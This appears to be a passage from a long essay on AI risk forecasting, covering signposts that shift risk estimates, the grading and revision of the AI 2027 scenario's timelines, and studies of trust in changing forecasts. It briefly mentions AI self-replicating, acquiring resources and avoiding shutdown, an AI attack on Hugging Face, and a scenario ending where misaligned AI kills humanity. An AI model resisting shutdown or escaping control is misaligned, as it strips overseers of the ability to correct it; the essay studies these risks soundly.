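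The possible rises and falls in an estimate, weighted by their probabilities, have to balance. In the first example, a 40% chance of rising 20 points balances a 60% chance of falling about 13. An author who can think only of events that would raise the estimate has either left something off the list or set the estimate too low.

### Questions that divide the worried from the sceptical

In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute began a systematic search for good AI signposts with 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them "superforecasters" with outstanding records on other subjects. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the two groups spent eight weeks looking for questions that would change their minds about the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting a million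 years. Nearly all the questions had answers due by 2030. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of catastrophe went from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' went from 0.10% to 0.12%.

Participants estimated how likely each event was and how high they would put the long-term risk if it happened. From these estimates, the researchers worked out how much each person could expect to learn from finding out whether the event happened. Their measure resembles the last row of the table above but uses a logarithmic scale, because they think a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

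The question that most reduced the groups' disagreement was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off "in the wild". The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would not settle it, because an evaluator must find all three abilities. In a typical pair of one worried person and one sceptic, learning the answer would shrink the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

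That is a tiny improvement for the best question, and most of it would come from the signpost not appearing. In that case the median worried participant would drop from 25% to about 23%. If evaluators did find the abilities, the median sceptic would rise from 0.1% to 1%, which would still leave the two sides far apart. The sceptics gave that finding only a 1% chance. They could not consistently have expected much movement, since someone at 0.1% can see at most a one-in-ten chance of ever rising to 1%.

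The worried participants disagreed about whether the finding should raise or lower their concern. Some thought it would mean that dangerous AI was closer, while others would take comfort that evaluators had caught the problem in time. An author who names a signpost therefore has to say in advance which way it would change their view. Otherwise, the same event can later be used to support either conclusion.

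Worried participants and sceptics would each learn most from finding that people like themselves had changed their minds. If at least three of five named alignment researchers, Christiano and Soares among them, halved their estimates by 2030, the median worried participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Colleagues' opinions are a bad signpost for a public warning, though they may be good evidence for an insider, because the readers who most need convincing don't trust those colleagues.

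In a second project, *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would significantly change their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI. They turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then rated a selection of these and the most popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Among questions due to be settled by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative, though this ratio is rough because there were only eight raters.

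The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm. One of the best was whether, by 2030, AI systems would do something like freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's people for over a year. The experts were more interested in advanced capabilities and in whether anyone had aligned an AI. So an author who hopes to persuade sceptics should name concrete harms. But the most convincing harms are unlikely, and by the time they happen it may be late to prepare. The sceptics in the first project said that two AI disasters with rising death tolls would raise their risk estimate to 1.3%, but they gave such disasters a 0.2% chance of happening by 2030.

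### Grading AI 2027

The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contained dozens of statements about how AI would develop, many with numbers and dates. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who had both helped write the scenario, reviewed its predictions for 2025. They scored each numerical prediction by pace, where 1 means progress matched the scenario and 0.5 means it was half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. In a later note, they put it closer to 0.75, using data up to July 2026.

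| What they scored | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation for the leading company | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Length of coding task AI completes 80% of the time | Rising along a forecast curve | 1.04 times the forecast pace, or 0.66 |
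| How much AI speeds up AI research | Rising during 2025 | By year's end, about where they had thought it started |

The coding-task row has two results because the graph published with the scenario contained an error. Progress matched the curve that the forecasters' model actually implied, but fell well short of the published curve.

The forecasts for revenue and the length of coding tasks therefore held up better than the one for research speed-up, though the forecast for the bug-fixing test did not. One reason is that anyone with the accounts can add up revenue, while measuring a speed-up means estimating how fast the same researchers would have worked without AI. According to a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, the scenario came out before a METR trial in which programmers took longer when allowed to use AI. That trial made the scenario's starting figure look too high. AI did become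 more useful during 2025, but from a lower base, so the speed-up forecast scored poorly.

Anthropic's technical staff had reported a median doubling of their coding speed, but the AI Futures Project estimated that AI software research as a whole had sped up by much less. Cotra later made a similar estimate.

Nine months later, research speed-up had gone from behind the *AI 2027* scenario to ahead of it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated a lead of five months from METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic. Research speed-up is probably the most relevant signpost for people who fear that AI will rapidly improve itself, but it is also one of the hardest to measure. Revenue is easy to measure, but it would also be high if the industry were successful and harmless.

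The graders could choose how to combine the scores. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, and seven signposts that all depend on how many chips companies buy provide closer to one signpost's worth of evidence than seven. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75%, but the graders averaged by category, which gave 58–66%. This made their own scenario look worse, so it is hard to accuse them of favoring themselves, but an author can avoid the question by publishing the weights beforehand.

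By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had also switched signposts. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), they preferred coding speed-up to the length of coding tasks for forecasting when AI would replace programmers, because nobody knew what task length would correspond to that point, or whether any would. That is a good reason, and they gave it openly. Forecasters who switch signposts should keep reporting the old one, or readers will suspect that they dropped it because it no longer supported their forecast.

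### A sceptic's list and a bet

People who doubt the warnings can name signposts too. Lunt (2025), in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, thought *AI 2027* was "way off" and published about twenty predictions for the end of 2027, reasoning that being right wouldn't count without a public record. Some are easy to check, such as the predictions that the market for AI companions will at least double and that no AI will produce a video game of 2025 quality in a month by July 2027. Others are harder to check, including the first, that "nothing particularly scary happens" beyond the sort of hype already around in 2025. Many people in the Engagious focus groups were horrified to hear about the attack on Hugging Face, which sounds like a failed prediction, but Lunt could fairly answer that nobody died.

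Lunt also predicted that AI still wouldn't produce important scientific breakthroughs "except by accident". In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI agents, to one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. The prediction was wrong on any ordinary reading, but "except by accident" leaves room for an argument that a plainer sentence would have prevented.

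Even a perfect score would not show that AI is safe, and Lunt doesn't claim it would. Lunt expects AI to become a major problem eventually, and compares a later arrival to learning that a gunman will shoot you in 15 minutes instead of five. The post's predictions are signposts for how fast AI improves.

The same is true of the best-known bet on the subject, which Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made in December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the ten tasks they agreed on. Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who can't program, and making "Nobel-caliber" scientific discoveries. Brundage staked $20,000 for charity against Marcus's $2,000, which on a straightforward reading makes sense only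 if he was at least 91% sure of winning (20,000/22,000). Early on, 54 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance in *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*. Because Brundage's estimate and theirs differ so much, they will learn a lot from the result.

Marcus and Brundage expected arguments about what would count as completing a task, so they left the decision to judges they would both approve, who may take months over it. They set a rough budget for each task so that an AI wouldn't fail merely because no company had bothered to try. After a mathematician raised concerns about the task of turning written proofs into a form computers can check, they specified that the AI must convert 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and get all 20 right. Changes like that are much easier to agree on three years before the deadline than in the last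 week.

But all ten tasks test capabilities. Both men worry about AI progressing too fast, so whoever wins, neither will have learned much about whether AI is dangerous.

### A capability that arrived early

The two kinds of signpost can be far apart in mathematics. In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% in September 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most other forecasters had predicted even slower progress. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7%.

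Three years before, the Forecasting Research Institute's participants had estimated how much an event like this would change the risk of catastrophe. The worried group gave AI a 10% chance of solving novel maths problems by 2030, and the sceptics gave it 20%. The median worried participant would put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it did and about 24% if it didn't. The sceptics would put it at 0.12% and 0.10%. Both groups thought the event was unlikely and would barely change their estimates of extinction risk. They spent no more than ten minutes on each question and may not have pictured a Millennium Prize problem being solved by 2026, so their answers are a weak guide to what they believe now. The answers are still better evidence than anything people say afterwards about what they would have thought.

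An early capability has some bearing on a conditional warning. The author who saw a 40% chance that AI would have a dangerous ability with no safeguard in place, and a 20% chance of catastrophe if so, estimated an overall risk of 8%. If rapid progress doubles the 40% to 80%, the overall risk doubles to 16%. The 20% doesn't change, because a test score doesn't show what such a system would do or how well people would respond. The mathematics result should raise the 40% only to the extent that skill at mathematics goes along with skill at breaking into computers.

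It also leaves less time to prepare, which is a good argument for urgency. Someone who writes "AI is years ahead of schedule, so the warnings were right" is claiming more than that. Todd's own scorecard includes a reason not to assume that one kind of change brings another, since he correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

This gap affects *AI 2027* as well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a forecasting survey, which Epoch helped analyse, as partly tracking the scenario's view of the world, in which AI automates AI research, capabilities surge and dangers follow. The numbers that could be graded for 2025 cover the early part of that scenario. A reader commenting on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* complained that capabilities are graded rigorously, but nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes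 badly wrong.

The reader exaggerated slightly, because the scenario did make one checkable prediction about bad behavior. The prediction was that 2025 would have no incidents as extreme as those of 2023–2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". A footnote had excluded cases where users deliberately provoked the AI, but this one was only partly provoked. The AI Futures Project called it a potential counterexample and left it unresolved.

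### Lists that can only confirm

Disputes like that one are hard to avoid entirely. One of the Forecasting Research Institute's questions was whether researchers would publish at least four examples of AI models independently pursuing aims such as acquiring resources. A participant objected that the forecast was "essentially meaningless" without knowing who would judge what counted. Expectations also affect what people imagine when they read a question. When asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, a worried person may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a technicality in a laboratory test. Their answers could differ widely even if they would agree completely about any actual event.

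A long list of warning signs can make a mistaken concern look confirmed. Suppose an author names ten signs and promises to be more worried if any of them appears. If each has a 20% chance of appearing even when the concern is wrong, and they are independent, the chance of seeing at least one is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. Readers get a fairer test if the author says in advance how many of the ten would have to appear to support the concern, and what it would mean if only two did.

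Like a warning, a signpost needs a deadline, because without one forecasters never have to lower their estimate when the signpost doesn't appear. The signposts should also include evidence that would count against the concern if it appeared, such as professional attackers trying for a year to make an agent escape and failing.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) sets a better example by stating what evidence would reverse each of its verdicts. It grades the main predictions of a 2024 essay that expected AI of human-level generality by 2027, judging three to be on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to call. Readers who disagree with a grade can at least see what would change it.

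### If the signpost never appears

Lunt worries that if none of the disasters in *AI 2027* has come close to happening by 2028, people may take AI safety about as seriously as they took the 2012 apocalypse in 2013.

By contrast, suppose an author had used the stolen-computers signpost and no case had occurred by the end of 2028. The author would then have published a reduction from 20% to 7% and explained the reason for it. By the time people looked back from 2031, the lower figure would have been public for two years. Critics could still say that 20% had been too high, but the published reduction would show that the author had responded to the evidence.

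None of the experiments on credibility tested whether audiences give credit for this, and many readers will remember the 20% and never see the 7%. Naming a signpost also commits the author to revising the estimate. If the deadline passes and the author keeps repeating 20%, anyone who kept the original warning can show that the author broke a promise, which damages credibility more than an unlucky forecast does.

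## Revising a published forecast: the case of AI 2027

An author who publicly cuts an estimate from 20% to 7% may look honest to some readers and unreliable to others. Weather forecasters also worry about looking unreliable, which can lead them to stand by a forecast they no longer believe. Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, give an example from Washington State. On a Wednesday in October 2016, forecasters warned of historic winds that Saturday. By late Friday the danger was clearly shrinking, but they didn't immediately downgrade the forecast. Saturday was windy, but not extremely so, and critics across the country accused them of gross exaggeration.

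### Changing a snow forecast

Burgeno and Joslyn tested whether changing a forecast reduces trust more than getting it wrong. They had students advise schools on whether to close for snow. Each student saw Monday's forecast of how much snow would fall on Wednesday, then Tuesday's. Students lost 2 points if they advised a school to close, and 6 points if they advised it to stay open and at least six inches fell. In the trials that the researchers analysed, half of the Tuesday forecasts differed from Monday's, usually by two inches, and half turned out to be two inches wrong. Students rated their trust in the forecasts from 1 to 6 after learning how much snow had fallen.

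| Experiment | Students | Trust: unchanged / changed | Trust: right / wrong | Trust: changed but right / unchanged but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 3.21 / 3.07 | 3.35 / 2.93 | 3.25 / 2.96 |
| 2 | 162 | 3.32 / 3.12 | 3.42 / 3.03 | 3.29 / 3.10 |
| 3 | 158 | 3.40 / 3.05 | 3.45 / 3.00 | 3.21 / 3.11 |

Changing a forecast reduced students' trust in it a little, but getting it wrong reduced their trust more. The last column gives the comparison that matters to a forecaster with new information. Students preferred a forecaster who changed and was right to one who did not change and was wrong, though in the third experiment the difference could easily have been due to chance.

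They also used the changes sensibly. In the first experiment, Tuesday's forecast had about seven times as much influence as Monday's on how much snow they expected. In the second, when Tuesday's forecast was for four inches, students closed the school 23% of the time if Monday's forecast had been different and 9% if it had been the same. They seem to have taken the change as a sign that the forecast was uncertain.

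Half of the students in the first experiment also saw the chance of six inches or more of snow. Seeing it made no difference to their trust, perhaps because the stated chance did not help predict heavy snow, which fell half the time whether that chance was 30% or 60%.

A later experiment, reported in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023), used better probabilities, which the researchers had adjusted to roughly match how often heavy snow fell. They gave 398 students 130 pairs of forecasts, most of them real ones from a 2017 snowstorm in the eastern United States. Average trust was 3.99 among students who saw a probability and 3.82 among those who didn't, and errors reduced trust slightly less when students had seen one.

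To the researchers' surprise, trust rose slightly this time when the forecast changed. Each inch of difference between Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts raised the odds of a higher trust rating by about 8%, and by more when students saw probabilities. Each inch of error raised the odds of a lower rating by about 15%. So being wrong reduces trust, but it isn't clear that changing a forecast does.

This is only partly reassuring for AI forecasters. A snow forecast made on Tuesday is usually better than Monday's because the storm is closer, and the students found out within moments whether it was right. Nobody can yet say whether an AI forecast from November 2026 is better than one from January. The students also rated only how much they trusted the forecasts to help them decide. Burgeno and Joslyn distinguish this from trust in a forecaster's intentions, which they did not measure. Critics of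 AI warnings often question those intentions.

### Telling people that the advice will change

Officials did face doubts about their honesty when their advice about Covid-19 changed. In *A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes*, Gretton, Meyers and colleagues (2021) first had 300 people in Canada and the United States read four short passages about the pandemic. One version stressed that the advice had stayed the same, for example that officials had recommended masks months ago and still did. The other stressed that the advice had changed, for example that officials had at first advised against masks. People who read about changes rated public health authorities' expertise 0.47 points lower on a seven-point scale. They also rated the authorities 0.31 points less trustworthy, though that difference was not quite statistically significant.

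In a second study, with 1,399 Americans, some people read a short notice before the passages. It explained that scientists keep finding better evidence, so authorities who always follow the best evidence will end up changing their advice. It also asked readers to imagine being in the authorities' position.

| | Advice described as consistent | Advice described as changed |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise, no notice | 5.30 | 4.91 |
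| Expertise, notice first | 5.01 | 5.09 |
| Trustworthiness, no notice | 5.17 | 4.80 |
| Trustworthiness, notice first | 4.98 | 5.08 |

Without the notice, stressing the changes lowered the authorities' ratings by about 0.4 points on both measures. The notice removed this gap, but partly because people who read that the advice had stayed the same gave lower ratings if they had seen the notice. A forecaster who announces that the forecast will change may therefore lose a little credibility if it never does.

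That is a small risk for someone forecasting AI, since almost everyone who estimates when a distant event will happen changes their estimate as news comes in over several years. Timing is a bigger problem. Gretton and colleagues showed people the notice only a few minutes before telling them about the changes. Someone who reads a notice in a forecast's foreword may have forgotten it a year later, and many people who hear about the change will never have seen the foreword.

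### The year in the title

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known AI forecast that its authors have publicly revised. In the scenario, published on 3 April 2025, AI takes over nearly all coding in early 2027 and is far better than the best humans at every intellectual task by December. In one of the two endings, it kills almost everyone in 2030. The authors called the scenario their "best guess" about what superhuman AI might look like and said their goal was predictive accuracy.

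Lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median, or even-odds, date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2027 when work on the first draft began in January 2024. He and his colleagues define AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In February 2025, two months before publication, he moved his median to 2028. Lifland's median was 2031.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that moving the story's events by a year or two would have taken a lot of work. All the authors still considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or close to it. The year also suited the project's history. Kokotajlo wrote the post *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presented the scenario as its long-promised sequel.

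A reader who took the title *AI 2027* to mean "we expect this in 2027" would therefore have been wrong about both men, and the title included nothing to correct the mistake.

### How the dates moved

The table follows one milestone, AGI as defined above. The April 2026 dates are approximate, because the authors reported only that their medians had moved about a year and a half earlier.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
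|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

During 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their dates back. Kokotajlo thought events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, and the two later estimated that progress on its numerical predictions was about 65% of the scenario's pace. Lifland also corrected errors in the model behind his forecast.

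In spring 2026, the forecasters reversed direction and moved their dates earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gave new dates for an Automated Coder, a lower bar than AGI. A company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was doubling about every four months, not every five and a half as they had estimated. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, that he lowered his estimate of the task length an Automated Coder would need to handle from three years of human work to one.

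The biggest change came on 10 November 2026, and the authors described it mainly by when they expected another milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%, the earliest forecast in the group. Less than three months later, Lifland and colleagues all thought it would probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially.

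Their main reason was METR's estimate of how fast AI was advancing at Anthropic. From it they calculated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of so large an effect by then below 4%. A result that surprising ought to change a forecast, but METR's figure was uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if the true pace at Anthropic, including speed-ups from other causes, were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they doubted these would overturn their main conclusions.

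With so many milestones, readers can easily compare dates for different events. The "2030" from January was for AGI and the "2027" from November was for an AI researcher, so a reader who compares them could wrongly conclude that Kokotajlo had moved his date for one event by three years. A fairer comparison uses the chance of AGI by the end of 2027. In his AXRP interview, recorded before the April update, Lifland thought Kokotajlo's figure was about 20%. By November the authors' figures ranged from 35% to 65%, which is still a very large change in less than a year.

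The assumptions had also changed. In their August 2026 update, the authors admitted that they had not made clear whether their dates allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down. From then on, every forecast assumed that AI would develop as fast as was technically possible. This assumption makes dates earlier even if nothing else changes, so readers need to know when the authors adopted it.

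How a forecaster's revisions look depends on where a critic starts counting. Kokotajlo's median fell from around 2070 in 2018, judging by a forecast he made then, to 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025. Over the longer period, both had mostly been surprised by how fast AI was improving. But every change Kokotajlo made between February 2025 and January 2026 moved his date later, so a critic who starts in 2025 sees something like a prophet who keeps postponing the end of the world.

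A run of changes in the same direction can be a sign that a forecaster is reacting too slowly, since someone who expects to move the date later next month should move it now. Kokotajlo moved his date later four times in a row. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all four would go in the same direction about one time in eight, so this is only weak evidence that he reacted too slowly.

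### A most likely year and a median

In January 2026 several newspapers and magazines reported that the authors had pushed back the dates in their forecast. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". On 27 January the AI Futures Project published a correction, in which it agreed that the dates had moved later but objected to how the articles had measured the change. Most had compared 2027, the most likely year in the earlier forecast, with a new figure based on medians.

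Those two numbers can be years apart even in a single forecast. Suppose that in early 2025 an author gives AGI a 9% chance of arriving before 2027, 16% in 2027, 13% in 2028 and 12% in 2029, with the remaining 50% spread thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2029, when the cumulative chance reaches 50%. If the author published the same forecast twice, a reporter who took the most likely year from the first and the median from the second would wrongly announce a delay of more than two years.

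The gap arises because AGI can't arrive earlier than now but could arrive decades later. One online commenter compared the scenario to a project plan. The steps might add up to four months, but you would tell your boss six because something always goes wrong. The *AI 2027* scenario left out most of the things that could cause delays.

The table gives different measures of how much later the forecast moved between April 2025 and January 2026. It treats a forecast that names only a year as the middle of that year, as the authors' graph does.

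| Comparison | Apparent delay |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's most likely year, old and new | 1–2 years |
| Kokotajlo's median, old and new | About 2½ years |
| 2027 and Kokotajlo's new median | About 3½ years |
| Lifland's median, old and new | About 3½ years |
| 2027 and Lifland's new median | About 7½ years |

The last comparison mixes two people's estimates as well as two statistics, and reporters also confused the two people. The project's website displayed the output of a model that used Lifland's estimates, labeled as his, but four of the outlets attributed it to Kokotajlo. The mistake was easy to make because Kokotajlo was better known, and the project later changed the default display to use Kokotajlo's estimates.

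Three outlets also implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Inc. went further, reporting in a headline that an expert had "Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". In the scenario, the deaths come three years later, and only in one ending. Lifland told AXRP that he put the chance of a misaligned AI killing all humans at under 50%. Reporters had turned a forecast of AI capabilities into a date for human extinction, a much bigger error than confusing two kinds of average.

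The AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame in its correction. It called the comparison wrong but "tricky", because it had not reported its old medians or its new most likely year very prominently. It also listed both men's forecasts going back to 2018, with links to what they had said at the time. The list is unusually candid, but it would have been more useful before the articles came out.

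By then Kokotajlo and colleagues had also added a paragraph to the scenario's foreword, writing that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". They dated the addition 22 November 2025, so it was already on the website when reporters wrote about the new model, which came out on 31 December. The added paragraph did not prevent the mistake. It gave no years for the medians, and anyone who had already heard the title had little reason to read the foreword.

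### The argument over the title

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who dislikes naming years at all, thought from the start that the title "AI 2027" was a mistake. In the discussion under his 2025 post about Open Philanthropy's forecasts, he said he had seen it as "sacrificing credibility come 2027 on the altar of pretending to be a prophet". He thought the authors had done this for short-term gains at the expense of more cooperative people. He hadn't complained at the time because he didn't expect them to listen.

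Kokotajlo was surprised. He and his colleagues had interviewed Yudkowsky for advice early in the project, and he was fairly sure they would have chosen another title if Yudkowsky had objected. Yudkowsky noted this as a possible error of his own.

The authors held a survey to choose the name. Kokotajlo's own favourites were *What 2027 Looks Like*, *Crunchtime 2027* and *What Superintelligence Looks Like*. He now thinks only the last would have been an improvement, though its proposed web address also contained "2027".

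The main defence of the title in the discussion was that other titles would have attracted less attention. That seems likely, but nobody can check it. Lifland told AXRP that the response was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected. He gave much of the credit to Scott Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. If the writing drew much of the attention, the scenario might have done nearly as well under a duller title.

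People focused on the date more than the authors had expected, and Lifland thinks the title contributed to this. He saw some good in it, because many readers came to accept that powerful AI could arrive soon. But others fixated on 2027 itself, or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median forecast.

Lifland has also defended the year on grounds other than publicity. He told a critic who found it disingenuous that using the most likely year is fair if it isn't at an extreme of the forecast and the authors are open about what it is. He said that drawing attention had not been an explicit reason for choosing 2027. In the argument with Yudkowsky, he pointed out that the scenario was obviously not a confident prediction and that the website had said so. The authors had said they were uncertain, but they later admitted that their medians had been hard to find, so by Lifland's own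 standard they had been only partly open.

Another commenter thought the title would hardly matter. If AI has transformed the world by the end of 2027, nobody will hold the year against the authors, and if it obviously hasn't, calling the scenario *AI 2029* wouldn't have helped. This overlooks the outcomes in between. Suppose that at the end of 2027 AI is doing most of the work in AI research but is nowhere near controlling the world. The authors would have been right about a great deal, but critics could point out that the year in the title had passed. Under the title *AI 2029*, the scenario would still have two years to run.

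The title probably helped the scenario spread, as its defenders said, but it probably also put the authors' credibility at risk, as Yudkowsky said. The authors could have kept most of the benefit by adding a subtitle such as "A story set in our most likely year, though we think later is more likely than not". It would have been clumsy, but even a reporter who saw only the cover would have read it.

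### Keeping a record that others can follow

An author can prevent most of this confusion by choosing one statistic at the start and using it every time. The chance by a fixed date is usually the better choice, even for something that will probably happen eventually, because a median can exaggerate small changes of mind. Suppose the chance of AGI in the illustrative forecast grows by 5 percentage points a year after 2029. If the author becomes slightly more sceptical and lowers the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 from 50% to 40%, the median moves two years, to the end of 2031. "From 50% to 40%" describes this change more accurately than "Forecaster moves date by two years", which sounds like a retreat.

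The statistic also has to keep tracking the same person's forecast for the same milestone. If the author adds a milestone, as *AI 2027* did with the AI researcher, the update should still include the old one. If several people contribute, each should have a separate line, since averaging Kokotajlo's and Lifland's January 2026 medians would hide the four-year gap between them.

Readers also need the old forecasts. The AI Futures Project now publishes its updates in separate dated posts, so anyone can look up what it thought in December 2025, April 2026 or August 2026. A writer with shorter updates could keep a table at the top of the original warning, listing the date, the figure and the reason for each change.

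The authors had also told people which way changes might go. The April 2026 update carried the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" An author can put that notice in the first version, where it will do the most good:

"I give AGI a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. My median is the end of 2029. The story is set in 2027 because that is the single most likely year. I will publish both figures again every three months, and I expect some changes to move the date earlier and others to move it later."

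A notice like this could become an excuse for poor earlier forecasts, because a forecaster can always say "I told you I would update" and point to the last revision before the event. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance for 35 months, then switches to 90% for the final month, after which the event happens. The last forecast gets an excellent Brier score of 0.01, but the average over all 36 months is a poor 0.79. Readers should weight each forecast by how long it stood, which the dated record lets them do.

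Until its November update, *AI 2027* had presented 2027 only as the most likely year, which would have been a fair answer to anyone who mocked the title in 2028. The update says that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. If it doesn't, that will count against the forecasters, though one miss proves little. A year without AGI would count against them less, because some of them gave AGI only a 35% chance of arriving in 2027.

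Their forecast also applies only if nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI down. In the same post, Lifland and colleagues urged companies to pause or slow frontier development, so they hope this condition fails. If 2027 ends without an AI researcher, the authors and their critics may disagree about whether a pause like Anthropic's on releasing new advanced models was "substantial", since it need not slow research inside the company. The authors could settle this now by saying how long a pause would have to last, and how many companies would have to join it, before their forecast no longer applied.
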